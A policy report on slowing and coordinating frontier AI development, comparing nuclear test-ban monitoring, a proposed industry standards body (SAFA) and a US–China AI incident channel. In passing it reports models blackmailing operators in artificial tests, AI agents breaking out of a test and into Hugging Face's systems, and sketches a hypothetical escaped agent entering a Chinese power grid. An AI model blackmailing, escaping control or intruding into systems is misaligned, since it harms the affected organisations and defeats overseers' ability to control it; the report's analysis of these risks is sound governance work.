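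Better data also resolved some old objections, including the concern that a country could hide a test by setting it off just after a large earthquake. In 1979 a Norwegian instrument happened to record a magnitude 5.8 earthquake on the Soviet Pacific coast and, one minute later, a Soviet nuclear explosion of less than one kiloton. The earthquake dominated the recording at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out clearly at 3.2 to 5.2 cycles per second.

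A more serious dispute concerned a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was violating it, because Soviet explosions produced strong seismic waves. In 1988 the two countries let each other measure a test on site. One seismic array in Norway gave the American explosion a magnitude of 5.1 and the Soviet one 6.9, although the yields were similar. The difference came from the rock at the two test sites, and the controversy subsided.

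### From experiment to treaty

A test ban quickly became politically possible. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain stopped in 1992. In August 1993 the Geneva conference decided to negotiate a full ban. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account. They began in early 1994, and the scientists presented their plan for the third test that March. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. The negotiators could hardly have invented and tested a seismic system from scratch in under three years.

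Ringdal and colleagues report that the negotiators could adopt the group's concept of a data centre directly and drew most of the 50 main seismic stations from those in the third test. Their account is not neutral, since Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, but the station lists support it.

The treaty's monitoring system also includes stations that detect sound in the atmosphere and the oceans, and others that sample the air for radioactive material. Few countries had shared any experience of these methods, so the experts had to work out during the talks what each could do. The negotiators still adopted all of them, and left out satellite monitoring mainly because of its cost. So not every part of the system needed twenty years of preparation, although underground tests were the hardest to detect and negotiators had failed to agree on them in 1963.

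### A working system for a treaty not in force

The finished system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) counts 307 of these 337 facilities as certified and operating. The early work produced a design, a prototype and trained people, but construction has taken another three decades.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea conducted between 2006 and 2017. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Floyd acknowledged in remarks reported by Rudaw that detection becomes much less certain below that size, but the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The stations also supplied data on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2011 Fukushima accident.

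The treaty is still not in force. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it still lacks ratification by nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that adversaries could cheat undetected. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

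Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand the on-site inspections that negotiators fought over in 1963. The CTBTO can only rehearse them, and it scheduled its third large exercise for October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems also threaten the monitoring.

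Even so, North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, whereas the nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. The monitoring system does not fully explain this decline, since the main powers had stopped testing before it existed. But because of the system, any government considering a secret test of military significance has to expect the world to find out.

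### The biological weapons protocol

Expert work on biological weapons in the same decade failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study how verification might work. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, ranging from surveys of scientific publications to inspections of laboratories. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. On that basis, negotiators worked on a binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and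 factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in spring 2001. In July the United States rejected the text and the approach behind it. Its ambassador argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biological defence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed.

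The cases differ most in what there was to detect. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves into other countries, which can record them without anyone's permission. A biological weapons programme produces no comparable signal. It can use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory and may need only a small laboratory, so inspectors have to go inside and may still learn little. The experts in Geneva could improve their detection rate by adding stations and better software, but VEREX could not have made a fermenter detectable from abroad.

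Seismic stations also expose hardly any commercial secrets, whereas visits to drug factories worried an industry with great influence in Washington. VEREX had less than two years and worked mostly on paper, although several countries held their own trial inspections. A longer programme of joint trials might have shown how to protect trade secrets during a visit, but it would not have solved the problem of detection.

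The United States has refused to ratify the test ban too, so politics explains less of the difference than it might seem to. The test-ban countries could build and run their stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect, while the biological visits depended on a protocol that no country had adopted. Early groundwork is less risky when it would be useful even without an agreement.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

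The most obvious difference is time. The Group of Scientific Experts needed eight years to reach its first large test and almost twenty to reach a full prototype, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of AI research leaves a year or two. However, the scientists spent much of their time waiting for faster communications and a change of leadership in Moscow. Using what they had learned since 1976, they went from a planning workshop for the third test in November 1993 to running the system every day by January 1995. AI engineers also have the advantage of being able to experiment on working data centres with the owner's permission, while the experts of 1958 had only one underground explosion to study.

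A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity and shows up in satellite images, so finding one is a little like detecting an explosion. Determining whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers is more like inspecting a fermenter, and would probably require equipment inside the building. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, so a limit on compute that is adequate one year may be too loose the next, unlike a limit in kilotons, a unit that means the same in 2026 as it did in 1958.

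A test-ban monitor only needs to detect an explosion after it happens, because one illegal test rarely changes the balance of power. But if a single AI training run could produce a dangerous system, monitors would have to detect the run before it finished.

Finally, the nuclear powers owned their weapons and test sites, so a government that wanted to cooperate could open them. Most frontier AI belongs to companies, which have trade secrets to protect, as the drug companies did. Anthropic's redactions during METR's review are an early example of this problem. But three companies could start joint trials of monitoring methods without persuading 27 countries to send delegates to Geneva.

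## A standards body run by the leading developers

In September 2026 reporters learned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to set up their own standards body, a more ambitious step than joint trials. It was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Leaders of all three companies had said earlier that month that AI development should slow down. Each company could slow down on its own, so it is not obvious why they would need a new organisation to do it.

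### Why no company slows down alone

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people across the industry think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can slow down alone. Part of the reason is financial. According to an argument Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

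Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B, counting both profit and safety. The numbers are invented.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together than race each other. But A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

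Outside audits can make keeping a promise to slow down the better choice. Suppose both companies have made that promise, and auditors have a 50% chance of catching one that secretly races, early enough for the other to speed up again without losing ground. If the auditors catch it, both companies get 1. Cheating then yields 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from keeping the promise. If the chance of detection is d, cheating yields 4 − 3d on average, so keeping the promise is better when d is above one third.

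However, A still does better by racing if it expects B to race. With a 50% chance of detection, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow down too. A standards body can help by getting all its members to start on the same day under the same rules.

Two companies that use different tests can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. With a shared test, they can agree on when a slowdown should start and when it can end. Alarming results might also weaken the incentive to race, since winning is worth less to a company that expects the winning model to escape its control.

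The standards body would include only the three companies. If all three stopped development completely, developers of open-weight models might catch up in cybersecurity in about six months. A slowdown among the three could allow some time for safety work, but a long one would need more participants.

### Earlier attempts at cooperation

The leading developers already have a joint organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people who might misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. For example, a company that discovers a new way to bypass safeguards can warn the others before criminals find it. But an agreement to share information gives the companies little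 more reason to slow down.

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed something much stronger in 2023. The scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar ones. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
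3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed. Or a law could require them to pause. Alaga and Schuett left open how badly a model must do to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar, although the answers would largely determine how often pauses happened and how much work they stopped.

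The developers did not adopt the scheme as a group. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company could set for itself.

Alaga and Schuett also cited a survey of 51 experts, who showed little support for laboratories scrutinising each other. But in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, after the owner had relaxed some of the usual filters. Both published their findings that August.

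Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in artificial scenarios. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at keeping hidden instructions secret, but worse than o3 at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

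The exercise showed that direct competitors can find real faults in each other's models without handing over the weights. But all the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay a release, and the companies used different tests, so the results were hard to compare. A standards body could require every developer to run the same tests before release.

### From proposal to plan

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed the current plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plan is for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would supervise it, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source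 developers.

The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored high enough on them as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, as well as attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. If the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

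Demis Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). His rivals preferred other models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with unsafe aircraft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

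At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

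By September the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Lehane said in OpenAI's statement of 9 September that shared standards should cover when to slow or stop development.

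In his own call, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though "progress will still seem fast". He also asked for independent auditors and global cooperation. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

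It is hard to tell whether these statements have changed anything. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress covers a whole year, so it would barely reflect a decision made in September. Without an agreed measure of pace, outsiders cannot check a company's claim that it has slowed down.

The version of the standards body that involved the government had stalled. In July the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, based on FINRA. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed new AI regulation. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Report: Google, OpenAI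 and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year") that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight.

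### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also set qualifications for auditors and turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific practices, 李 reported.

A promise to monitor models for unauthorised behaviour, for example, means little without details. A standard could specify how much of a company's internal AI use the monitoring must cover, how soon a person must look at an alert and which records an auditor may see. Lehane called monitoring the most urgent place to start. If a model breaks into an outside organisation's protected systems during development or testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, he also wants the company to notify that organisation promptly.

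The companies had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, already does some of this work, but some members of the companies' working group doubt that it has enough resources. The companies were also still discussing who could join. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

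The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly push to form an AI safety standards body"). People under discussion for other posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Barnes and Christiano's other roles show how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest. Barnes runs METR, which might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and advises CAISI.

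As of December 2026, SAFA still appears to be only a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. When reports of the plan appeared in late September, the companies had not announced a chief executive, settled the membership rules or said how SAFA would enforce its standards.

### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). But it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that approves most of its rules and can review its penalties.

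| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Main penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No release in the United States | Not announced |

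A developer that left SAFA could still release its next model immediately, whereas a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop working as a broker.

Industry funding causes problems even with a government supervisor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the credit-rating business, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but public representatives can have conflicts of interest too.

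Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep the industry from funding the people who write the standards. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while independent institutions ran the tests. Nguyen and colleagues would also make companies commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. METR had no such guarantee during its review of Anthropic.

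Access should include models that a company uses only internally, as they also recommend. Hassabis's 30-day review would come just before release, when a model may already have spent months writing code and running experiments inside the company. If the main danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, that would be too late. But a body that could examine every company's unreleased models would be a very attractive target for spies.

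### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that jointly delay their products limit what customers can buy, much as factories do when they agree to cut production.

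Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Most of SAFA's reported functions carry less legal risk. Courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against any harm to competition, and a company that follows common rules for reporting incidents can still release whatever it likes. The risk is higher if a standard keeps competitors out of the market or if the companies discuss launch dates. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an independent auditor could notify other developers when a model fails, which might avoid some antitrust concerns.

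SAFA has no government supervisor, so its legal position is weaker than FINRA's. The Supreme Court has held that securities law can displace antitrust law for conduct that the SEC closely supervises. A purely private body could not use that defence.

Companies could get more protection from a safe harbour, a rule that shields specified conduct from legal liability. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination existing law allows, and Winter and Bullock also recommend such guidance. Officials could issue guidance fairly quickly, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. Congress can limit those claims, as it did in 2004 for standards organisations with open and balanced procedures. That law does not protect the companies that take part in those organisations, so SAFA's members would need a broader one.

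A narrow safe harbour for AI could cover the exchange of test results and incident reports, as well as temporary pauses that a federal agency had approved. The usual antitrust rules would still apply to prices, customers and ordinary release dates. In the meantime, the companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, which requires no new law.

### Objections to SAFA

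Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those laboratories decide who writes them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cost is part of the problem, because Google can afford audits, security checks and a month's wait before release, but they could ruin a small competitor.

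Supporters reply that small companies would be exempt, and Hassabis would exclude every model below the frontier. In a post that The Code archived, an Anthropic representative wrote that the company tries to design policies that slow down frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. The representative cited California's AI safety law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Exemptions like these would address the concern for most start-ups, but not for a company about to reach the frontier, which would have to follow rules written by the rivals ahead of it. SAFA could give such companies seats on its board and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry.

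Open models are harder for SAFA to cover. Their developers cannot recall weights after release, so they have the most to gain from testing beforehand. If SAFA leaves them out, a company's model could fail the tests and a similar open model could still spread freely a few months later. If it includes them on the same terms as closed models, it could favour companies that sell access, which can promise to fix problems after release. Testers could judge an open model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, but some open models would then fail where closed models with the same abilities passed.

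Huang calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". Nvidia profits from developers' race to buy its chips, so Huang has an interest in the outcome, as do the companies behind SAFA. Even if he is right about extinction, SAFA would still have useful work to do, such as requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents.

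The lack of outside enforcement is a more serious weakness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough. Someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern without solving the problem.

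SAFA could publish the names of members that failed an audit and include financial penalties in its membership contracts. Large customers and insurers could insist on certification. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and false claims to meet a safety standard might count as deception. These measures would probably stop a company from skipping an incident report. They would be much weaker against a company that expected to dominate the market by racing, because losing a certificate would matter little compared with what it hoped to win.

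Lehane says that industry standards should complement binding federal rules, not replace them. If Congress passes such rules, SAFA could save the new regulator time by supplying definitions that companies have already used, experienced auditors and a record of past incidents. But lawmakers who dislike regulation could point to SAFA as a reason to do nothing. The companies could make that harder by requiring SAFA, in its charter, to hand over its records and submit to federal supervision as soon as Congress creates a regulator.

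## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Neither SAFA nor Congress could give orders to Chinese developers, but an AI agent that escapes from a company in one country can reach computers in the other within seconds. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, but they settled very little else. The channel is a standing line for telling each other about serious accidents or misuse.

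### From Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, while the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the make-up of the delegations and recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts.

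That November, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, but neither offered the other a way to check it. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that officials held no further AI talks until September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

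Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This time the trade negotiators took charge. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was sensible because the trade teams already met often, but expected it to shift the talks towards export controls.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that China did not immediately say whether it would accept. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days after the meeting for a state visit.

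### What the two governments wrote

Each government published its own account of the summit. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and CCTV News published China's list of eight outcomes the next day in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach eight-point consensus"). The table takes the American wording from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the English wording of the Chinese version from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

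| | White House | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence (SI)", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" every time |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it, to exchange views on risks and benefits | They "agreed to establish" it, for the same purpose |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | They agreed to establish a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
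| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

Most of these differences are small, but the name could cause trouble. An American duty officer might take an "SI incident" to mean one involving an unusually powerful model, and a Chinese officer would have no reason to read it that way.

The bigger change is between Bessent's proposal and the final wording. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent had suggested a notification mechanism for incidents related to national security. That suggests each side has to tell the other about such incidents, whereas the communication channel in the final wording only gives them a way to do so. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would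 give.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the channel meant Beijing was adopting the narrower American approach. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the China–US AI dialogue").

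The two militaries separately agreed to speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's list of outcomes does not specify which channel would be used to report an accident involving a military AI system.

### The November talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. In Washington two months earlier, Xi had called for AI development to stay "always under human control", The New Indian Express reported.

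The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but not the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered far less, but both governments had put it in writing, while news reports of the new understanding rely on Bessent's account.

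It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet. The September texts record an agreement to create one but give no opening date. The two governments could have connected and tested a line since then without announcing it, so a lack of publicity is only weak evidence that the channel isn't working. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of talks planned for November. The presidents discussed AI that month, but their conversation does not replace a working meeting of specialists.

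### A hotline that worked and calls that went unanswered

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argues that the two countries should look to the past for ways to reduce the risks of AI. The obvious model is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. Before it existed, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive in full. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports home by commercial telegram, which a bicycle messenger collected.

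The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. It used two teleprinter circuits, one by cable and one by radio, and no telephone. Each leader wrote in his own language, so translators could work from a text instead of guessing at tone of voice. Each side encrypted its messages with keys it had delivered in advance through its embassy. The agreement made each government responsible for keeping the link running and delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so they would notice a fault before a crisis.

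The hotline was useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, in waters where the Soviet navy was also operating. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. A message about an AI accident would have much the same purpose, to keep the other side from mistaking the accident for an attack.

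China and the United States have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither has been dependable. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had called, the phone had rung for hours in "an empty room". In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

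The equipment was good enough in both cases. Chinese officers rarely have the authority to speak in a crisis before the party leadership has decided on a position. Beijing has also treated military contact as a favour it can withdraw. It cancelled several sets of talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists regard hotlines as harmful because they think hotlines encourage risk-taking, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. An AI channel could fail for the same reasons, so the two governments would need to decide in advance who answers and what that person may say without asking permission.

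### What the channel needs

The September texts mention a channel but do not describe it. The two governments would still need to settle at least six matters before duty officers could use it at night. The answers in the table are only examples.

| Element | Question to settle | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events call for a message? | An AI system enters important computer networks in the other country without permission, or seems likely to |
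| Contacts | Who sends and who answers? | A named desk in each capital, staffed at all hours |
| Authentication | How does a desk know that a message is genuine? | Codes exchanged beforehand through the embassies |
| Format | What must a message contain? | A short form in both languages: what happened, when, which systems, how to stop it, what is still unknown |
| Time limit | How fast must each side act? | A first message within an hour of learning of the incident, a reply within 30 minutes |
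| Secrecy | Who may see the message and use it? | Officials and engineers who need it for defence; no publication without consent |

A channel staffed around the clock would be cheap. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled takes about five people, allowing for holidays. A desk with an officer, a translator and an engineer on every shift would need about fifteen staff in each capital.

Suppose at 10 pm on a winter Saturday in Washington, an American company discovers that an AI agent has broken out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The agent has entered the control network of an electricity company in China, where it is 11 am on Sunday. It has not switched anything off, but copies of it are still running on the network.

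The company calls the American desk at 10.30. By 11.15 the desk has sent Beijing a form with the time of entry, the addresses of the affected machines, the commands that stop the copies and a statement that the US government did not order the intrusion. The Chinese desk checks the code, confirms receipt at 11.30 and calls the electricity company, whose engineers isolate the machines by 1 am Washington time. Over the next few days, the desks exchange further forms about the cause.

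If the governments have not defined an incident, American officials may spend the night debating whether to send a warning, because there has been no blackout. If the governments have not named contacts, the warning may go to a trade official who is at lunch. And if the Chinese desk cannot authenticate the message, it would be right to ignore it, because a hacker might also tell a power company to enter certain commands. A phone call from a familiar official would not authenticate the message either, because AI can now imitate voices.

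A vague format could produce a message such as "an AI problem may affect energy infrastructure", which would alarm the Chinese government without helping the engineers. Without a time limit, both desks may wait for their superiors to approve every sentence. The electricity company might then find the intruder before any warning arrives, trace it to American servers and report an attack. Without secrecy rules, the American company may refuse to explain how the agent got in, for fear that someone will use the same method against American power stations. China might also keep quiet about the damage if it expected the information to leak to the press.

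Even a channel that works perfectly can't prove that a message is true. Chinese officials might suspect that the reported accident was really an attack that someone had noticed too early. They would be more likely to believe the message if it contained details that engineers could check within minutes, such as commands that stopped the copies, and if earlier warnings had been honest.

The channel should carry questions as well as warnings. If criminals anywhere used an open-weight Chinese model to attack an American hospital, neither government would know at first who was responsible. The American desk could ask whether Beijing recognised the software, and a quick denial with technical evidence might prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

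A government has to hear about an accident before it can use the channel, so the channel also depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

### Why it might achieve little

Neither country has promised to limit anything, or even to use the channel. Some supporters see this as an advantage. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, says crisis channels would not constrain American AI development, but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also started as talks. The 1963 hotline did not restrict any weapons either, and it was still useful in 1967. But because neither government is obliged to use the US–China channel, its value depends on their willingness to do so.

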